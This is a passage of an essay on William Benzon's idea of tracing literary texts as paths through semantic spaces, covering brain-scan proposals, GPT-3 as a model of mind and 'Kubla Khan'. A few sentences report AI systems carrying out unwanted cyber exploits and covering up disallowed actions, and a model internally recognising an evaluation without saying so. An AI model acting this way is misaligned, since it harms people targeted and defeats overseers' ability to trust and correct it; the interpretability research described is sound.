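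It is also unclear whether movement in any of these spaces corresponds to what a reader experiences. Underwood points out in *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?* that scholars who want to measure surprise typically measure change in a story's verbal texture. But surprise and verbal change don't always occur together. A description of new scenery might greatly change the average of a long window without surprising anyone. In *Heart of Darkness*, a servant announces Kurtz's death in four words, "Mistah Kurtz—he dead", which would hardly change that average.

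### Poetic form and the critic's judgement

Someone therefore has to judge which movements matter, and Benzon wanted trained critics to do it. He explained why in an email to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman about scoring "Kubla Khan", starting from the physicist Hermann Haken's remark that the trick with dynamical systems is to find low-dimensional phenomena in them. For example, a full description of a gas needs dimensions for every particle, but physicists can say a great deal about the gas from its temperature and pressure alone.

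Benzon proposed that poetic form does something similar for language. In his account, the meaning of a passage is a path through a high-dimensional space, and form "carves out" a few of those dimensions and makes them "sharable", so that two people can contemplate the poem together.

The scores were his way of finding those few dimensions. He named four oppositions: human and natural, auditory and visual, male and female, and expressive and volitional. With three possible scores on each, a line can occupy any of 3⁴ = 81 positions, and the poem's 54 lines trace a path among them. But the scores are not obvious. In the second line, "A stately pleasure-dome decree", the dome is visual and the decree is auditory, so a critic could defend any of the three scores on that opposition.

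Researchers could use such scores to calibrate a virtual reading by computing an axis from *human* to *natural* and comparing each line's position on it with the critic's score. Where the two disagree, either the axis is poor or the critic has missed something. However, if the researchers keep adjusting the model until it reproduces the scores, the agreement is no evidence for the critic's reading. They would need to test the adjusted model on other poems. They would also need several critics to score each poem independently, because one person's table cannot show that readers share its dimensions.

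Benzon thought that critics' vague talk of "inside" and "close" kept them in a style of thought that had run its course. A semantic space has no inside, and two critics can compare distances in it only after they agree on which space to use. The *GraphLit* results suggest that this choice can change the answer. Benzon also thought that literary texts would require their own new computational concepts in addition to ready-made methods.

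### A path through a listener's brain

Benzon had hoped to find the poem's few dimensions in EEG recordings, which track the brain's electrical activity, but Freeman never got back to him. In May 2022 he made a new proposal in *Virtual Reading, Phase 2*, modelled on a 2016 *Nature* study by Alexander Huth and colleagues. Huth's team had people listen to stories in an fMRI scanner, which records blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Because the researchers knew which words a listener was hearing at each moment, they could estimate how sensitive each voxel was to each of roughly 1,000 words. They used these estimates to map meanings across the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

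Benzon wanted to do the same with the *Confessions*. Each listener would hear one book per two-hour session, for thirteen sessions and 26 hours in total. He wanted to scan the whole brain, not only the cortex, to include the centres of emotion and motivation. Each point in his space would represent the state of the whole brain at one moment, and the sequence of points would be the brain's path through the text. He calculated that a million voxels with 1,000 pieces of information each would require a billion dimensions.

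This figure appears to be a thousand times too high. At any given moment each voxel has one activity value, so a million numbers describe the state of the brain as the scanner records it. The billion numbers are the sensitivities, which the researchers estimate from the whole recording and then treat as fixed. They don't change from moment to moment and so add no dimensions to the path. In symbols, a simple version of the model is

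a(t) ≈ W s(t),

where a(t) is the list of a million activity values at time t, s(t) describes the current words with 1,000 numbers, and W is the table of a billion sensitivities. Benzon compared his billion dimensions with the hundreds of billions of parameters in machine-learning models, but parameters correspond to W, not to a(t).

The path would occupy far fewer than a million dimensions. The activity that this model can predict from the words spans at most 1,000 dimensions, because s(t) has 1,000 numbers. The recording also limits the number of dimensions, because a scanner that takes an image every two seconds produces 46,800 images in 26 hours, and a path through that many points can span at most 46,799 dimensions. Benzon's plan to project the path onto two or three dimensions is therefore a less drastic reduction than he thought, though still a severe one.

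Such a study could show whether the leap between Books 10 and 11 has a counterpart in the listener's brain activity. Researchers could test whether a text's path predicts changes in that activity better than the loudness of the voice or the path of a shuffled text does. With several listeners, they could also see which parts of the path people have in common, which would directly test Benzon's idea that some dimensions are shareable. Even a close match would not show whether the listeners had understood Augustine.

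The schedule would need to change first. With one book per session, a difference between the scans for Books 10 and 11 could come from the books or from the visits, since the listener may be more tired or lying in a slightly different position on one of them. Playing the same short passage at the start of every session would help researchers separate the effects of the book from those of the visit.

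Benzon proposed the experiment but did not carry it out. Humanists would do the close reading, working out what the text is doing at each point of the path. He doubted that anyone would attempt it soon, because it would be very expensive and require cooperation between departments that rarely work together.

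## How Benzon applied the idea to language models

In July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users, Benzon argued on his blog that GPT-3 is a model of the mind. The argument extended a weaker claim he had made in 2017 about semantic spaces.

### From texts to minds

In 2017 Benzon claimed only that a semantic space reflects "in some way" the structure of the writers' minds. He reasoned that people write to communicate, so they must use words in similar ways, and some of those similarities show up in the computed space.

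The 2020 argument has four steps:

1. Meanings have positions in a high-dimensional mental space.
2. When someone writes, the order of the words and the distances between them on the page depend on the relative positions of their meanings.
3. Training works back from the order and spacing of the words to the positions of the meanings.
4. GPT-3 is therefore a model of the mind, though an incomplete one.

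Benzon expected readers to reply that GPT-3 is only a model of language. He asked where language resides, if not in the mind. He compared GPT-3 to the plastic ships he had built as a boy, which left out most of what is in a real ship but were still models of ships.

He assumed the first step without argument. The second leaves out grammar. An English speaker puts the verb between the dog and the liver it eats, while a Japanese speaker puts the verb last. If the three meanings have the same relative positions in both speakers' minds, something other than those positions must account for the difference in word order.

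The third step is harder to defend, because different mental arrangements can produce the same text. If a text reveals only the distances between neighbouring words, and *river* is 4 units from *station* and *station* is 4 from *ivory*, the distance from *river* to *ivory* could be anything from 0 to 8. Another text with *river* next to *ivory* would narrow this down, and billions of words narrow down a great deal. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since rotating the whole arrangement leaves every distance unchanged. But a person who admires a plan and one who despises it can both write "That's a bright idea". Benzon himself used this sentence in 2023 to show that intonation can reverse what a speaker means, and written text doesn't record intonation.

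The order in texts also comes partly from the world. A commenter called B333 made this point in an exchange that Benzon (2023) reprinted in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*. Writers mention men riding horses far more often than horses riding men, since only the first happens in real life. Benzon could answer that facts about horses get into texts only through writers' minds. But a program that learned this regularity might have learned something about riding without learning anything about how people think of it.

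In 2018 Benzon compared statistical semantics to listening to an engine's noise. GPT-3 could reproduce the order in texts without working like a mind, just as a loudspeaker can reproduce engine noise without containing pistons. Unlike a loudspeaker, GPT-3 continues sentences that nobody has written before, which is evidence that it has some internal structure, but not that this structure is arranged like a human mind's.

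### One author or many

Benzon had already addressed another difficulty in December 2018, in a New Savanna post about Michael Gavin's semantic space. Gavin had computed the space from 18,351 documents by many authors, so it was unclear whose mind it would reflect. Benzon replied that the authors shared English and that one can treat them as "one somewhat idealized corporate author", as long as one remembers what one is doing. Gavin was in effect asking this author to read Milton while we look over the author's shoulder.

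This works for what the writers have in common but can misrepresent their differences. Gavin told Benzon that seventeenth-century writers often used *pleasure* to mean command, as in "the pleasure of the king". Satan does not have that sense in mind when he looks at Eve in *Paradise Lost*. If *pleasure* means command in half the corpus and enjoyment in the other half, its single vector falls somewhere between the two senses, where it may match no writer's usage.

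GPT-3 copes better with this because it computes a contextual state, a vector for a word in its particular context. Benzon's 2020 argument doesn't mention these states. He proposed to treat GPT-3's "parameter space" as the model of the mind, but the parameters are the 175 billion numbers that training sets and then leaves alone. A trained GPT-3 is a single point in parameter space, and it stays at that point however much text it processes. What changes from word to word is the state, a list of 12,288 numbers at each of 96 layers. (Benzon's 2022 plan for brain scans mixed up the same two things.)

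The distinction also affects one of the limits he acknowledged. He wrote that the mind is fluid and can act on its own, whereas GPT-3 seems static, only reacts and cannot initiate action. The parameters are static, but the states are not. "Only reactive" was a fair description in 2020 but no longer fits well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that AI systems have carried out unwanted cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. People still start these systems, but they don't specify every action.

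### Meaning and the coloured dots

By March 2023 Benzon was more precise about which part of the mind a language model might capture. In a variation on his cipher example, he imagined replacing every word in the training texts with a dot of its own colour, which would make no difference to the model. He concluded that meaning exists only in people's heads and that the model uses the positions of words in a space as a "proxy" for it.

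Benzon divided meaning into intention, which is what a speaker is doing with a sentence, and semanticity, which has two parts. *Relationality* is how words relate to one another. For example, pines and oaks are trees, and trees grow and burn. *Adhesion* links a concept to the world. *Salt* adheres through taste, while *NaCl* adheres through a chemical theory, and the two words don't refer to quite the same substance, since table salt contains impurities. An abstract word such as *charity* adheres through the whole pattern of a charitable act. Benzon thinks language models have only relationality, and he finds it remarkable that they do so well with it.

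One reader objected with a thought experiment. Suppose that people like us, on another world, received everything ever written in English and nothing else. They would probably work out most of the language in time and learn a lot about Earth. So either the texts contain some adhesion, which would survive the change to dots, or relationality alone can convey facts about the world. Benzon conceded a good deal in his reply, saying that relationality provided most of what the reader wanted from "meaning". He could have added that the people on the other world have bodies and surroundings, so they can match the patterns in the texts to rain, hunger and weight, which a model trained only on text can't do. He did accept that systems with access to more than text are a different case.

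The relational part has experimental support. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2024) represented a sentence by the continuations that a model is likely to produce after it. To compare two sentences, they sampled continuations of both and scored every continuation after each sentence by the geometric mean of its words' probabilities. For example, if the words of a two-word continuation have probabilities 0.5 and 0.08 after the first sentence, its score is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2. If both probabilities are 0.1 after the second sentence, its score is 0.1. The logarithms of these scores differ by about 0.69, and the distance between the sentences is the average difference over all the samples.

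Ten to twenty samples per sentence were enough. Two ways of saying that a man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword were close together, while sentences about a man playing a flute and a dog barking at a fly were far apart. The distances generally agreed well with people's judgements of similarity. The method can also represent one-way relations, such as that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. A distance between two points can't express this because it is the same in both directions. This counts against the first step of Benzon's argument, at least if positions are supposed to capture every relation between meanings.

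Liu and colleagues tested what models do with sentences, so two models with different internal arrangements could get the same results. The experiment supports Benzon's claim that relations between meanings can be recovered from text, but not his claim that the model's space resembles a mental one.

### Three kinds of path

Benzon and others use "path" or "trajectory" for three things in a language model that are easy to confuse. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the words of a text.

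- The path through fixed word vectors is v(w₁), v(w₂), v(w₃) and so on, or the averages of these vectors over a window. It is what a virtual reading records, and a repeated word always returns to the same point.
- The path of contextual states is h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, where hᵢ depends on all the words from w₁ to wᵢ. A repeated word usually has a new state, because more text has come before it.
- A continuation is a series of new words. The model gives each possible next word a probability, a program picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text.

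The word *crane* shows how the first two differ. Its fixed vector is the same for the bird and the machine. In a model like GPT-3, its contextual state after "On the building site, the" differs from its state after "In the marsh, the". But *crane* has the same state in "The crane flew away" and "The crane lifted a beam", because the model has processed only "The crane" by then. The model's states start to differ at the next word. Contextual states would also complicate Benzon's search for ring composition, because when a text repeats a word, its fixed vector is the same, but its state also reflects everything in between.

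In July 2022 Benzon moved his 2017 post on virtual reading back to the top of his blog, with a note that the idea might help in "thinking about and evaluating" text by models such as GPT-3. One would let the model generate a continuation and then trace the finished text through fixed word vectors. This could check whether a generated story drifts away from its opening more than human stories of the same length do. Contradictions would be much harder to detect, because changing "Kurtz is now dead" to "Kurtz is not dead" moves the centre of a 150-word window by only 1/150 of the distance between *now* and *not*. Benzon did not try out his suggestion.

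The following year he connected virtual reading with *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), an essay by the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong about treating generated text as a kind of physics, Benzon recommended Wolfram's section on "semantic laws of motion". He then remembered a working paper of his that "speculates on this sort of thing", and also cited the 2006 study of twelve books.

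Wolfram treats a text as a point in a "linguistic feature space", and a model traces a trajectory through that space as it continues the text. He wondered whether laws restrict where a meaningful text can go next, and looked for them in GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. At each step he plotted the most likely next words, which formed a fan pointing in a more or less definite direction. But when he followed the most likely word for 40 steps and plotted the path in three dimensions, he found no clear pattern and wrote that "this seems like a mess". He did not rule out that a simple law would appear in other coordinates.

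Wolfram and Benzon both picture a text as a path, but Wolfram wanted a rule for the next step while the text is still growing, and Benzon wanted the shape of a path that an author had already finished. A messy plot of 40 words is therefore not evidence for or against a pattern across the 38,000 words of *Heart of Darkness*.

Researchers can now attach descriptions to the contextual states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the state. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6,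 they revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

The method describes one state at a time, not the shape of a trajectory. Applying it to every word of a story could produce a running commentary on the path, which is closer to what Benzon wanted than a line on a graph. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a critic would need to check the commentary by other means.

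A critic would also have to choose a layer, since every layer has its own state for each word. Two layers may give different paths for the same text, just as two semantic spaces may. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

### A new point in "Kubla Khan"

Benzon's most detailed literary use of these ideas is a pair of posts from March 2023 on Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", the poem that his semantic networks had never fitted. In his analysis, lines 1 to 11 of the poem's 36-line first part are about Kubla, his decree and his dome, with images of light and space. Lines 12 to 30 are about the wailing woman and the fountain, with images of sound and time. Lines 31 to 36 blend the two. Coleridge calls the result "a miracle of rare device" in line 35 and "A sunny pleasure-dome with caves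 of ice!" in line 36.

"Rare device" and the sunny dome come from the first group of lines, and "miracle" and the caves of ice come from the second. People make a device on purpose, while a miracle just happens. The last line, which Benzon calls the poem's emblem, returns in line 47, "That sunny dome! those caves of ice!", at the centre of the second part.

He suggested that this emblem is a new point in semantic space. Words such as *stately*, *pleasure* and *caverns* have positions before anyone reads the poem, but the poem relates them in new ways and so creates a point that "did not pre-exist" it. The coordinates themselves were always available, but he observed in the second post that most points in such a space probably have no concept attached, so it is more accurate to say that the poem gives meaning to an empty location.

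Fixed word vectors can't represent this, because the average of the vectors in line 36 is the same whether the line follows the first 35 or stands alone. Contextual states can, because the state at "ice" depends on those earlier lines. Benzon may have compared the poem to in-context learning because in both cases the context establishes something that the words don't have on their own. A model learns in context when it picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters, as when it continues "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" with "maison".

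So far this is only an analogy. Researchers can measure in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve as examples accumulate, but Benzon measured nothing comparable for the poem. Showing that the state at "ice" changes would not be enough, since almost any preceding text would change it. One could remove lines 12 to 30, see whether the state moves away from the fountain and the caves, and compare this with the effect of removing nineteen lines from another poem. A newly written poem with the same structure would be better, because language models have almost certainly processed "Kubla Khan" many times in training, and their parameters may already connect the dome with the ice before they read line 1.

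Benzon also described the first part as a path that builds towards the emblem (line 36), which lies at the centre of the territory the path has covered. The path then leaps to the "damsel with a dulcimer" (line 37) and later comes back through the emblem (line 47). This is easier to check. Line 36 should be closer than the other lines to the average of the first part, and line 37 should be far from it. The return at line 47 would prove little, because that line repeats the words *sunny*, *dome*, *caves* and *ice*.

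Benzon valued the vector picture as a "mechanistic" way to think about how the first two groups of lines come together in the third. A point represents only the result of that process. He admitted that much was left to explain, including the rest of the path, the rhythm and the rhymes.

### Words and the whole brain

Benzon's "Rough Notes on Virtual Reading" (January 2026) came out of three days of conversation with ChatGPT 5.2. Benzon says in his New Savanna post that ChatGPT wrote the abstract, the summary and most of the main text. He listed himself as sole author because he supplied the prompts and the direction.

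According to the abstract, language models work mainly from "linguistic traces", whereas human writing and reading involve the whole brain, including emotion, memory, perception and the regulation of the body. On this view, a text is a trace of everything the brain was doing, so its path through word vectors should show the influence of nonverbal forces. ChatGPT worded the abstract, but the interest in the whole brain is Benzon's own, since in 2022 he had wanted to scan all of it.

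This view of language models is more modest than the one he held in 2020, when he identified the mind with the brain's state space (the set of all the states its neurons and synapses can be in) and called GPT-3 a model of that space. In ChatGPT's summary, such a model is "at best a partial proxy" for what a whole brain does.

The summary supports the contrast by noting that only a fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons are in the neocortex, which it loosely treats as the seat of language. That fraction doesn't show how much the other neurons influence the text. The path alone doesn't show what influenced the text either. A sudden turn towards dark words might come from the author's fear, a change of scene or the need for a rhyme, so the 2020 difficulty of working back from text to mind applies here too.

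### Current models and Prospero

The "Rough Notes" are an example of a computer system discussing literary theory at length, and current models also write poems and stories. In 1976, a system that could read Shakespeare seemed a fantasy to Benzon and Hays, but they wanted one in order to learn how reading and writing work. Benzon (2017) wrote that Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was an engineering project, so it needed to give useful answers but did not need to reach them as a person would. He was not writing about today's language models, but the same distinction between useful results and a humanlike process applies to them.

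Language models exceed what Prospero was meant to offer in one respect, because an operator can save every number they compute. Sonnet 129 is about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and GPT-3's states alone for the poem come to roughly 180 million numbers. But this record is hard to interpret. Prospero's record would have shown a step from desire to shame along a link that a person had named in advance. No one has labelled the numbers in GPT-3, so a researcher would first have to find out which of them, if any, correspond to that step.

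Asking the model to explain its reading doesn't solve the problem. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, Claude's developer, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's account of how it understood *Othello* may therefore leave out much of what happened inside it.

Lindsey's team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, the nearest modern equivalent to what Benzon and Hays hoped to get from Prospero's records. Over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal states into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in monitoring, though not as a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering",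 as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could label many of the parts, as Hays's students labelled the nodes of their networks, but they would still have to work out how those parts act together over the fourteen lines of a sonnet.
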